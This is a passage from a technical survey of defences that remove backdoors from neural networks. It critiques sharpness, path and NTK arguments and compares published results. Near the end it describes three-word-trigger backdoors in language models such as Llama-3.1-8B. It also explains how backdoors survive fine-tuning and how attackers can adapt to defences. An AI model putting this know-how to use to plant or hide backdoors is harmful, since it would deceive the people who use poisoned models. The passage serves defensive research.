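Iwahana and colleagues also used the reconstructed TAC to choose which neurons to prune. It had identified high-TAC neurons better than the older scores, but pruning a fifth of the neurons still left an average ASR of 46.02%, and fine-tuning afterwards left it at 47.87%. For BadNets, pruning reduced the ASR to 37.74%, but fine-tuning on clean images raised it back to 100%. Even with a good ranking, the neurons that remained after pruning still carried much of the backdoor, and any bound on their contributions would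 also have to hold after fine-tuning changed their weights.

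## Explanations from the shape of the loss landscape

Fine-tuning changes all the weights at once, so scores for individual neurons are a poor measure of its effect on a backdoor. Several groups have therefore studied the loss as a function of all the weights together. This function is called the loss landscape because each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground there. Gradient descent moves downhill on this landscape.

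The landscape depends on the data used to compute the loss. A backdoored network has a low loss on clean images and on triggered images labelled with the attacker's target, but a high loss on triggered images with their correct labels.

Training ends near a minimum. The minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply in some direction around it, and flat if it rises slowly in all directions. The usual measure comes from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Moving the weights from a minimum by a small vector d raises the loss by about ½ dᵀHd, so a move of length r raises it by at most about

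½ λ_max r²

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. If λ_max is 574, a move of length 0.1 can raise the loss by 2.9, which is more than the loss from guessing among ten classes (2.3). If λ_max is 2.8, the same move raises it by 0.014.

### The argument that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, argue that a poisoned network ends up in a sharper minimum than a cleanly trained one because it has to fit both clean and triggered data. They also argue that suitable fine-tuning on clean images moves the network to a flatter minimum, where the trigger no longer works. They present these claims as two conjectures, support them with measurements and leave the mathematical analysis to later work.

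Their defence, natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF), retrains only the last layer, with the update

θ ← θ − α F⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

where α is the learning rate. F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Multiplying by its inverse lengthens the step in directions that barely affect the predictions. For CIFAR-10 the last layer has only 5,120 weights, so computing the inverse is feasible. With 500 clean images, they obtained these results for BadNets:

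| Network | λ_max | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 573.8 | 100% | 92.96% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer | 556.1 | 98.27% | 90.17% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of all layers | 4.42 | 4.87% | 85.92% |
| After NGF on the last layer | 2.79 | 1.86% | 88.32% |

Three other attacks showed the same pattern. Flatness and a low attack success rate (ASR) clearly occur together in these networks. But the repaired networks are several times flatter than a network that never had a backdoor, which had a λ_max of about 20, so the repair did more than undo whatever sharpness the backdoor had added. Training that moves the weights far enough might both flatten the minimum and disrupt the backdoor, without either effect causing the other.

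A later method from the same group helps to separate the two effects. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, minimise

L(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σ_i F̄_ii (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

where Tr(F), the sum of F's diagonal entries, stands in for sharpness. The last term holds back changes to weights that matter for clean images (θ̄ is the supplied model's weights and F̄ its Fisher matrix). The fast version of this method, FIP, changes only a few hundred numbers per layer. Over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it left attack success rates between 0.1% and 2.6%. Without the sharpness penalty they were between 2.7% and 6.4%, down from nearly 100%. The penalty therefore accounts for only the last few points of the drop, although fine-tuning without it may also have flattened the network.

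The two papers' measurements are not independent. For four attacks, they give identical sharpness figures and attack success rates for NGF and FIP, although these methods change different weights. They also give the same sharpness figures for the backdoored networks, but the 2023 paper describes the data as clean images, while the 2024 paper includes triggered images with their correct labels. If the figures include triggered images, the high values may directly reflect the backdoor's effect on those images, and a defender without the trigger could not reproduce them.

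### What the theorem about sharpness proves

Karim and colleagues support the first step with a theorem. Suppose that, between any two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂, the gradient of the loss changes by at most L_c‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ on a clean image and at most L_b‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ on a triggered image with its correct label. The theorem states that L_c < L_b and that the gradient of the overall loss changes by at most L_b‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Since λ_max can't exceed such a constant, they infer that backdoored networks tend to be sharper.

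The whole argument depends on the inequality L_c < L_b, which the proof justifies only in words. The reasoning is that a few weights hold the backdoor, so a small change to them stops the network responding to the trigger and abruptly changes the gradient on triggered images. This assumes that backdoors are fragile, which is close to what a removal theorem would have to prove.

Even if the inequality were proved, the conclusion would not follow, because a higher upper bound on λ_max doesn't make λ_max itself higher at the minimum where training stops. The constants also cover all weight settings, so a backdoored network and a clean one with the same architecture have the same constants when measured on the same images. Karim and colleagues acknowledge having no theoretical guarantee that their method removes a backdoor.

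### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

The FT-SAM defence also seeks flat minima, but for a different reason. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) asked why ordinary fine-tuning fails against attacks such as Blended. In their experiment, it reduced the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The backdoored network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were small and the weights hardly moved. Neurons that respond strongly to the trigger received no larger gradients than the others, but they tended to have larger weights.

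FT-SAM therefore trains the network to do well even after a harmful change ε to its weights:

min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

where T is a diagonal matrix containing the sizes of the weights, |w_i|. At each update, the program approximates the worst change by

ε = ρ T²∇L / ‖T∇L‖

and then updates the original weights with the gradient computed at w + ε. If two weights of 3 and 0.1 have equal gradients, the first moves 900 times as far as the second during this temporary step, so the method disturbs large weights most.

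Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate from 95.71% to 38.81%, and FT-SAM reduced it to 2.47% with no loss of clean accuracy. The paper contains no proof about backdoor removal, and its explanation relies on weight sizes and gradients instead of measured curvature.

Its results for ordinary fine-tuning also conflict with those of Karim's group. With 1% of the training data, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 87.98% for the Blended attack after fine-tuning, while Karim and colleagues measured 4.77%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points in Zhu's experiment and 6.5 in Karim's, so Karim's version probably changed the network much more. This fits the suspicion that the size of the change matters at least as much as flatness.

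### Rescaling the weights

Sharpness has a more basic weakness as an explanation, because the rescaling that can distort TSBD's neuron scores also changes sharpness without changing any prediction. Take a neuron with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, both positive, and suppose the loss is ½(uv − 1)². The minimum is wherever uv = 1, and there

λ_max = u² + v².

With u = v = 1, λ_max is 2, and with u = 10 and v = 0.1, it is about 100. Both settings compute the same function, since only the product uv matters. A penalty on sharpness could therefore cut λ_max fifty-fold by moving a network from the second setting to the first, without changing any prediction, including those on triggered images.

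The possibility of rescaling rules out a theorem that infers a backdoor from a large λ_max alone. It doesn't explain the measured gap between 20 and 574, because those networks came from ordinary training without rescaling.

FT-SAM's matrix T addresses this objection by limiting each change relative to the weight itself, so u becomes u(1 + a) and v becomes v(1 + b), where a and b are bounded. The new product is uv(1 + a)(1 + b), which is the same for both settings. Sharpness defined this way stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. However, most of the evidence that backdoored networks are sharper uses λ_max, which such rescaling can change. A proof based on a scale-free measure would also need to show that flat networks ignore triggers.

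### Backdoors in flat regions

An attacker can try to put the backdoor in a flat region from the start. Karim and colleagues tested this by adding a sharpness penalty to the training of a BadNets network. As the penalty grew, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 76.04%, so flatness and the backdoor conflicted to some extent, but the attack was still a serious one. FIP also removed this backdoor less completely than the ordinary one, leaving an attack success rate of 6.95% instead of 1.86%, and clean accuracy after the repair was 3.6 points lower.

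*BadCLIP++* (2026) describes an attack on models that match images with captions. Its backdoor loss, the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's chosen output, is flatter than that of an earlier attack, and the paper argues that this lets the backdoor survive larger steps of clean fine-tuning. The argument holds if the backdoor loss rises slowly in every direction, because a moderate move away from the minimum then leaves the attack working. NGF and FIP seek flatness in a different loss, the one computed with correct labels, so the findings don't contradict each other.

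*Assimilation Matters* (2025) finds smooth, bowl-shaped loss landscapes in backdoored models and irregular ones in benign models. These landscapes show how the loss changes with a reconstructed trigger feature while the weights stay fixed. A claim that backdoored models have sharp or flat landscapes means little unless we know which loss it concerns and what varies.

### Retuning a repaired network

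A second argument is that repaired networks stay too close to the backdoored network they came from, which makes the backdoor easy to restore. Min, Qin and colleagues, who showed that repaired models quickly relearn a backdoor, based this argument on a retuning test and a study of the path between the repaired and backdoored networks.

The retuning test trains the repaired network for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images. For CIFAR-10, between one and ten of these are triggered images with the target label, less than 1% of the number used in the original attack. The rest are clean and preserve ordinary accuracy. The same test is applied to a never-poisoned network and to one repaired by "exact purification" (fine-tuning on images that carry the true trigger and their correct labels).

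The table gives the ASR after retuning for ResNet-18 with 5% poisoned training data. The label-consistent attack poisons images without changing their labels. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Feature shift tuning (FST) resets the last layer. Before retuning, every network in the table had an ASR below 6%.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
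|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Exact purification | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% |
| i-BAU | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% |
| FST | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.80% | 68.57% | 99.97% |

Across the tested settings, models defended with ANP and FST regained about 82% and 85% ASR on average. The FST result matters for reset defences because it shows that fresh weights in the last layer don't prevent relearning. The FT-SAM result is a problem for the sharpness argument, because a handful of images brought the attack back even though moving to a flatter region had stopped the original trigger from working.

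The test separates repaired networks from clean ones only within a narrow range of triggered-image counts. Min and colleagues used five BadNets images because, they note, ten would significantly raise a clean network's ASR too. In one exception, with 1% poisoning, the Blended attack's ASR reached only 0.82% after ANP and retuning.

### The path back to the backdoor

To explain these results, Min and colleagues examined the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the repaired weights W₁:

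W_t = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁, for t from 0 to 1

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss, or the error, has no barrier along the straight line between their weights, meaning that it never rises much above its level at the ends. On clean images, there was almost no barrier for any of the defences. On triggered images, where the error is defined as 1 − ASR, the ASR for most repaired networks climbed above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

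Min and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that backdoored and repaired networks lie in separate basins of the landscape. The error on triggered images is near zero at one end of the line between them and near 100% at the other, so it must rise somewhere along the way, and such a rise is not a barrier in the usual sense. The two networks share a basin when judged by clean error, the ordinary standard. The position of the rise is more informative, because it shows how far the repaired network can move back towards W₀ before the trigger works again.

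Their defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to move this point. It uses triggered images reconstructed by BTI-DBF, with correct labels, together with clean images. At each update it takes a temporary step of length ρ from the current weights W back towards W₀, computes the gradient there, and applies it to W. In effect, it minimises

L( W + ρ (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖ )

so the network has to ignore the reconstructed trigger even after moving part of the way back.

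PAM worked well in the retuning test. For the networks in the table, the average ASR after retuning was 4.55%. Over the other settings with at least 5% poisoning, the averages ranged from 0.95% on CIFAR-100 to 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet, where PAM cost nearly five points of clean accuracy. Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, lengthening the step reduced relearning:

| Step length ρ | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | Clean accuracy after repair |
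|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.33% | 33.29% | 94.03% |
| 0.3 | 2.07% | 10.06% | 93.64% |
| 0.5 | 1.67% | 2.69% | 93.34% |
| 0.9 | 1.00% | 0.30% | 91.99% |

They also combined BTI-DBF's images with ordinary sharpness-aware training. Those networks relearned the backdoor to between 92% and 100%, so the direction of the temporary step seems to matter more than general flatness. However, the main CIFAR-10 experiments used ρ = 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't match ρ to it, although Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ by watching clean accuracy.

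Distance from W₀ can't be the whole explanation. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged but can move the weights far from W₀ and change the entire line connecting the two. Gradient descent would retrain the reordered network in exactly the same way, apart from the neurons' positions, so the backdoor would return just as fast. The defences tested don't reorder neurons, so the line may still be a useful diagnostic for them. A theorem would need a measure of distance that such reorderings don't change.

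### From the landscape to a theorem

Both arguments face the obstacle that the clean loss around a network doesn't determine how the network responds to a trigger. Suppose a hidden neuron computes relu(z − 0.5), where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and passes its output to the target class with weight v. Networks A and B both contain this neuron and differ only in v. In A, v = 25, so the trigger adds 12.5 to the target's score. In B, v = 0, so the trigger has no effect.

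This neuron stays inactive on clean images even after small changes to the weights, like the backdoor neurons that clean unlearning can miss. The two networks therefore have the same clean loss, gradient and Hessian, and any sharpness measure based only on small weight changes has the same value for both. The straight line between them also has no clean barrier. Fine-tuning on clean images will change both networks in the same way as long as the neuron stays inactive, so v remains 25 in network A. (Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would reduce it slowly.) Min and colleagues measured something similar in real networks, where the ASR changed from nearly 100% to almost nothing along paths with almost no clean barrier.

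One could rule out network A by assuming that every backdoor leaves a mark on the clean loss. For some scale-free measure of sharpness S, the assumption might read

ASR(θ) ≤ C · S(θ) + η

with the same constant C for every model that the attacks in A can produce. Flattening would then remove the backdoor by definition, so all the difficulty lies in justifying the inequality. Fine-pruning would deal with network A by removing the silent neuron, but an attacker could respond by making the neuron fire faintly on a few ordinary pictures.

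A better-founded link comes from looking further away on the landscape. Many triggers turn an image x into Mx + q, where M blanks or fades some pixels and q supplies the pattern. If the first layer is fully connected, with weights W and constants b, then

W(Mx + q) + b = (WM)x + (Wq + b).

The network therefore gives the same outputs on triggered images as it would on clean images if its first-layer weights were changed to WM and its bias to Wq + b. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so if the changed network's average loss on clean images is at most ℓ, the original network misclassifies at most a fraction ℓ/0.69 of triggered images. With an average loss of 0.1, it would misclassify at most about 14% of them.

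So a network satisfies a removal guarantee if its clean loss stays low at every setting that corresponds to a trigger in T. Small-scale flatness isn't enough, because those settings may be far away. In network A, the trigger corresponds to raising the neuron's constant by 1, and the clean loss is unaffected until the constant has risen by 0.5. FT-SAM evaluates the loss a finite distance away, but it takes only one approximate uphill step and does not certify the whole region. Requiring a low loss at that distance in every direction would be too strict, since some directions correspond to repainting the pictured object. Another problem is that convolutional layers use the same constant at every position in the image, so no change to their actual weights reproduces a patch in one corner.

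The distance argument needs a limit on how far retuning moves the weights. Suppose the correct class leads the target class by a margin m on a triggered image, and this lead shrinks by at most K for each unit of distance the weights move. Retuning that moves the weights by less than m/K cannot restore the attack on that image. PAM encourages this kind of margin, but only in the direction of W₀ and only for reconstructed triggers. A proof would need a bound on K in every direction retuning might take, and in deep networks the obvious bounds multiply from layer to layer, as the neuron-level bounds do.

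## What training dynamics say about fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning repairs a network by moving its weights along a path across the loss landscape. If we could calculate that path, we could calculate what fine-tuning does to a backdoor. There is no general formula for the path in real networks, but there is one for networks that are linear in their weights, and several groups have used it to approximate real ones.

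### Treating the network as linear

Let θ_b be the weights of a backdoored network and f(x; θ) one of its outputs, say the score of the target class. For small changes to the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_b) + φ(x) · (θ − θ_b)

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, calculated at θ_b and then held fixed. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation. The kernel is the function k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), which measures how much a training step on image x′ also changes the output on image x. If the two gradients are perpendicular, k is zero and training on one image doesn't affect the output on the other. The approximation works best for very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training.

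Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), use it to explain why backdoors persist. Suppose clean training moves the weights from θ_b to θ_c, and this movement is perpendicular to the gradient at a triggered image x_b. Then φ(x_b) · (θ_c − θ_b) = 0, and the formula above gives

f(x_b; θ_c) = f(x_b; θ_b).

The output on the triggered image does not change, so the attack still works. The proof takes one line because, in a linear model, the assumption and the conclusion are the same statement. What matters is whether real training comes close to satisfying the assumption. (Some backdoors persist by cryptographic construction and don't need it.)

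Zhang and colleagues treat poisoning as two tasks learned one after the other, because networks learn the trigger so quickly. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets reached 100% within 10 epochs, when clean accuracy was only 71%. They also trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. Its ASR was still 100%, with a clean accuracy of 91%. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Lin's group, in which a short period of ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.48%. Different step sizes could explain the conflict, since larger steps removed more of the backdoor in Lin's tests.

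### An upper bound on the backdoor loss

For gradients that are not exactly perpendicular, Zhang and colleagues bound the backdoor loss r, the mean squared difference between the network's output on triggered images and the output the attacker wants. Let Δ(x) be the amount by which clean training changes the output on x. Since (u + v)² is never more than 2u² + 2v²,

r_after ≤ 2 r_before + 2 E[ Δ(x_b)² ]

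and, in the linear approximation,

E[ Δ(x_b)² ] ≤ (1/n_b) ‖K⁻¹‖² ‖ỹ‖² Σ k(x_c, x_b)²

The sum runs over all pairs of a clean image x_c and a triggered image x_b, and n_b is the number of triggered images. K is the table of kernel values between clean images, and ỹ lists the residuals, the differences between the clean images' labels and the network's outputs before clean training. If clean and triggered gradients are nearly perpendicular, the sum is small, so the backdoor loss stays small and the attack survives.

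The published proof assumes that the matrix of clean gradients is invertible. This requires exactly as many clean images as weights, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the network has about 11 million weights. The same bound holds without this assumption as long as K is invertible, because gradient descent in the linear model ends at the nearest weights that fit the clean labels.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that, conversely, a large sum makes the backdoor loss large and so weakens the attack. This doesn't follow, because an upper bound only limits how large the loss can be. Backdoored networks usually fit clean images well, and if the fit is perfect, ỹ is zero and clean training changes nothing, however much the gradients overlap.

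Proving removal requires a lower bound, and the linear model provides the start of one:

√r_after ≥ √E[ Δ(x_b)² ] − √r_before

Large overlaps and large residuals don't guarantee a large change Δ in the output on triggered images, because the effects of different clean images can cancel. Even a large Δ doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because its direction matters. If the attacker wants an output of 1 and clean training raises it to 3, the backdoor loss is 4, but the attack is stronger than before. A removal theorem therefore has to show that the target's score falls below the score of the correct class.

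### The measured angles

Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the average loss gradients of clean and triggered images for thirteen attacks on CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs, eight of the angles were between about 70 and 79 degrees, and the other five were smaller. The Composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, had the smallest angle at 43 degrees, compared with 42 degrees for the clean network.

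They count about 70 degrees as orthogonal, following earlier work on wide networks. But two random directions among 11 million weights would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of perpendicular, so 70 degrees indicates a real overlap. If the gradients have equal length, a clean training step that changes the clean output by 1 changes the triggered output by 0.34 at 70 degrees and by 0.19 at 79 degrees. The measurement also doesn't test the theorem's assumption directly, because the theorem concerns the gradient at each triggered image and the total movement of the weights.

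The paper's other measure is linearity. Zhang and colleagues select the 3% of neurons that respond most to triggered images, add noise to their inputs, and measure how well a linear formula predicts the change in their outputs. The clean network scored 0.47 and the BadNets network 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They attribute this to the trigger producing large activations, which keep the neurons in the range where their non-linear function is a straight line. They conclude that a single flat boundary can separate triggered from clean inputs and that this boundary persists through clean training, though they base this conclusion more on the measurements than on a derivation.

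Zhang and colleagues then put forward the hypothesis that pruning and unlearning defences work best against highly orthogonal attacks, because the backdoor and ordinary recognition occupy more separate parts of the network. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after NAD | ASR after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 0.99 | 1.51% | 0.87% | 3.80% |
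| LIRA | 73° | 1.00 | 60.37% | 100.00% | 21.69% |
| SIG | 72° | 0.77 | 79.08% | 96.47% | 0.88% |
| WaNet | 65° | 0.82 | 1.86% | 1.31% | 1.74% |
| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.82 | 0.58% | 2.13% | 3.46% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 99.87% | 99.01% | 94.27% |
| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 91.27% | 93.89% | 94.90% |

The hypothesis fits the attacks at the two ends of the table but not those in the middle. NAD failed against two of the eight attacks with angles of about 70 degrees or more, and succeeded against three of the five with smaller angles.

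Experiments that kept the trigger fixed provide better support. When Zhang and colleagues trained a patch backdoor to be less confident, the angle fell from 79 to 66 degrees and the ASR after NAD rose from 1.81% to 17.81%. When the patch worked only on images from one class, the angle ranged from 47 to 50 degrees and the ASR after NAD ranged from 11.51% to 43.09%. The poisoning rate made little difference to the angle.

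The hypothesis still conflicts with the theorem. NAD trains on clean images, and the theorem implies that such training does not affect a perpendicular backdoor, yet the hypothesis predicts that NAD will remove this kind of backdoor best. If both are right, successful repairs must depend on changes too large for the linear approximation to hold.

### A network with two neurons

A small example shows what overlap does to a defence that uses clean unlearning. Suppose a network tells frogs from aeroplanes with the score

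f = 1 − 2 relu(us) + 10 relu(wz + rs)

where s is 1 if the picture shows a frog and 0 if it shows an aeroplane, and z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "aeroplane", the attacker's target. Let u = w = 1 and r = −0.01, and let training change only these three weights. The score is 1 for a clean aeroplane, −1 for a clean frog and 8.9 for a frog with the trigger.

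The second neuron carries the backdoor and outputs zero on every clean image. Like the silent neurons described earlier, its weights can't change during clean training, so its neuron weight change (NWC) is zero and it ranks last. A defence that reset the top-ranked neuron would make the network classify every frog as an aeroplane while leaving the backdoor intact.

Even so, the gradients for a clean frog and a triggered frog are 82 degrees apart instead of 90, because both pictures activate the first neuron. An angle below 90 degrees therefore doesn't show that clean training affects the backdoor.

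If r is +0.01 instead, the second neuron has an output of 0.01 on clean frogs. The gradient has magnitude 10 for r and 2 for u, so one step of clean unlearning moves the backdoor neuron's weight five times as far as u, and the backdoor neuron now ranks first. Setting it to zero removes the backdoor and shifts a clean frog's score by 0.1. The angle is now 44 degrees.

Clean unlearning can find backdoor neurons only if the network also uses them on clean images, but resetting them preserves accuracy only if they contribute little to recognising those images. A neuron that fires faintly on many clean images meets both conditions. If it fired on only one frog image in a hundred, its average gradient would drop to 0.1 and it would rank below the first neuron. If it supplied much of the network's ability to recognise frogs, it would be easy to find, but resetting it would make the network much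 worse at recognising them. An attacker who knows the defence can try to create backdoor neurons of either kind.

Ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor from either version. In the second, it lowers r to make frogs score more clearly as frogs, but only until r drops below zero. The neuron then outputs zero on clean images, so fine-tuning can no longer change it, while the trigger still adds nearly 10 to the score. The linear approximation doesn't capture this because it holds the gradients fixed. The backdoor survives despite a large overlap, so the upper bound on the backdoor loss can be large even when fine-tuning removes none of the backdoor.

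This is only an illustration, since real backdoors involve many neurons and layers. For one kind of defence, it suggests the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis, because clean unlearning finds the backdoor at 44 degrees and misses it at 82. Their tests didn't include a defence that ranks neurons by NWC, so this result and their hypothesis could both be right.

### Random labels, then recovery

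*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes SEAM, a method that aims to make a network forget everything and then restore only its ordinary task. SEAM first trains the network on a few clean images with random wrong labels until its accuracy on them collapses, to below 20% when there are ten classes. It then trains the network on other clean images with correct labels until accuracy returns to 97% of its original level.

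With 50 CIFAR-10 images for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery, SEAM left attack success rates between 1.17% and 3.67% for two attacks on four architectures. Zhu and colleagues score a repair by subtracting the attack success rate from the repaired model's clean accuracy, then dividing by the original accuracy. With clean data equal to only 0.1% of the training set, SEAM scored 85% and NAD scored 19%.

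They explain the forgetting stage with the NTK. In the linear model, training on the wrong labels changes the outputs on any set of images X by

A (K + λI)⁻¹ ỹ

where A holds the kernel values between X and the forgetting images, K the values among the forgetting images, and λ is a small constant. A wrong label makes each residual as large as possible, since the network was nearly certain of the correct class. Zhu and colleagues conclude that random wrong labels cause the most forgetting on every input, including triggered ones.

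But the size of ỹ alone doesn't determine the size of the change. The proof obtains a lower bound by assuming that A is symmetric and invertible. A generally isn't symmetric, because it compares two different sets of images. If clean and triggered gradients are perpendicular, A is zero and the backdoor isn't forgotten. Forgetting therefore requires these gradients to overlap, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the backdoor doesn't return during recovery because triggered images have little in common with the recovery images. Both stages use clean images of the same kind, so the overlap can't easily be large in the first stage and small in the second.

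The linear model also counts against this explanation, because in it the forgetting stage makes no difference if both stages use the same images and the second runs until the network fits every correct label. Training moves the weights only along the gradients of those images, and only one point reachable this way fits all the correct labels. Fine-tuning therefore ends at that point regardless of how much training on wrong labels came first. SEAM uses separate images and stops early, so forgetting could have some effect. But SEAM's large advantage over fine-tuning, which scored only 44% on CIFAR-10 with the larger clean set, probably comes from non-linear changes. Zhu and colleagues found that forgetting altered the layers near the output most and left the early layers largely intact.

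SEAM is less reliable against other attacks. After SEAM, an attack designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network still had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 22%. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the ASR after SEAM was 27.02% for the Reflection attack and 52.35% for the Composite attack.

Zhu and colleagues say that SEAM disables a backdoor without removing it completely. They restored the attack's success rate to at least 89% by fine-tuning on 10,000 images when more than 4% of them carried the trigger. They didn't run this test on a clean network, which might also learn a backdoor from 400 triggered images, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the original backdoor remained.

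### Training against the worst shared trigger

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, take a more direct approach. Their defence, i-BAU, solves

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ_i L( f(x_i + δ; θ), y_i )

The inner problem is to find the one pattern δ that does the most damage when added to all n clean images, and the outer problem is to change the weights so that the network classifies those images correctly even with δ added. The pattern is shared because a fixed trigger is the same for every image, whereas ordinary adversarial training chooses a separate perturbation for each one.

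Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Zeng and colleagues account for this by adding a term to the gradient:

∇ψ(θ) = ∇_θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

where H is the average loss being optimised, ψ(θ) is its value at the δ found for weights θ, and ∂δ/∂θ describes how that δ moves when the weights change. They approximate this last factor with second derivatives.

On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images, i-BAU reduced the success rates of seven attacks from nearly 100% to between 3.42% and 18.30%, and clean accuracy fell by one to three points. With only 100 clean images, it reduced one attack's success rate to 4.00%, but accuracy fell by eight points.

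The paper's first theorem bounds the error in the calculated gradient, which shrinks as the search for δ takes more steps. The theorem assumes that H is strongly convex in δ, or bowl-shaped. This is the wrong assumption for a search that maximises H, because a bowl has no highest point in its interior. H would have to be concave, or dome-shaped, for the argument to work, and the loss of a neural network is generally neither convex nor concave.

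The other two theorems come closer to a removal guarantee. For a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

Pr( error on x + δ ) ≤ R + 2B(χ + C)/√n + 3√( ln(1/ξ) / 2n )

R is the share of the defender's images on which the correct class fails to lead by a chosen margin when δ is added. B limits the size of the weights, and χ limits the length of an image. The theorem extends robustness from the defender's images to new ones. According to Zeng and colleagues, a comparable bound for perturbations chosen separately for each image has an extra factor of √d in the second term, where d is the number of input values. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10, so limiting T to shared patterns makes the second term much smaller.

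The resulting numbers are still too large to be useful. With 5,000 images, B = 1, C = 10 (the value in the experiments) and χ = 30 (about the norm of a typical CIFAR-10 image), the middle term alone is 1.13. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is trivially true. The version for neural networks has a leading factor above 20 when the margin is 1, and that factor is then multiplied by the norms of all the layers.

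Both theorems also assume the robustness that i-BAU is supposed to produce. R has to be small for the worst δ, but i-BAU uses gradient steps to find some harmful δ and doesn't prove that no worse one exists. The theorems cover only triggers that add a fixed pattern to an image, which excludes WaNet's warping and triggers that differ from image to image.

### Removing one backdoor can remove others

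A theory of repair should explain two results from 2026 on how training on one set of examples can affect a backdoor. The first comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), which studied six language models from three families, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE").

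They removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. Each removal took 20 training steps, with about 200 triggered samples in all. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average attack success rate was close to 100% after other types were removed, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. The control run had no effect on any backdoor, which matches the persistence result that training on clean text alone left every backdoor working.

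The same pattern appeared in the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing one of these removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later.

To explain which removals spread, they measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block when a given trigger was present. They then compared these changes with those from removing that trigger's own backdoor. The ASR was low where the two sets of changes were similar, with an average rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models. Some of this correlation is probably automatic, because any training that stops a trigger from working will make the activations resemble those of a successful removal. The measure also includes only the size of each change, so changes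 in opposite directions can look identical.

The linear approximation offers a simple account. If training changes the output on trigger 1 by R₁, it changes the output on trigger 2 by about

R₁ k(x₁, x₂) / k(x₁, x₁)

so removal spreads when the gradients for the two triggers overlap. The overlap is the same in both directions, but the effect need not be, because the backdoors can differ in the length of their gradients and in how much the output has to change. This could explain why the fixed-sentence backdoors affected others more than others affected them.

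Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown backdoor. Their evidence is limited because all the triggers had the same form. The models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row, which would not help against a trigger such as a date or a writing style.

### Clean data can strengthen a weak poison

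Second, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor rather than dilute it. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the label 7. The fine-tuning data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Afterwards, adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network answer 7 only 9.8% of the time.

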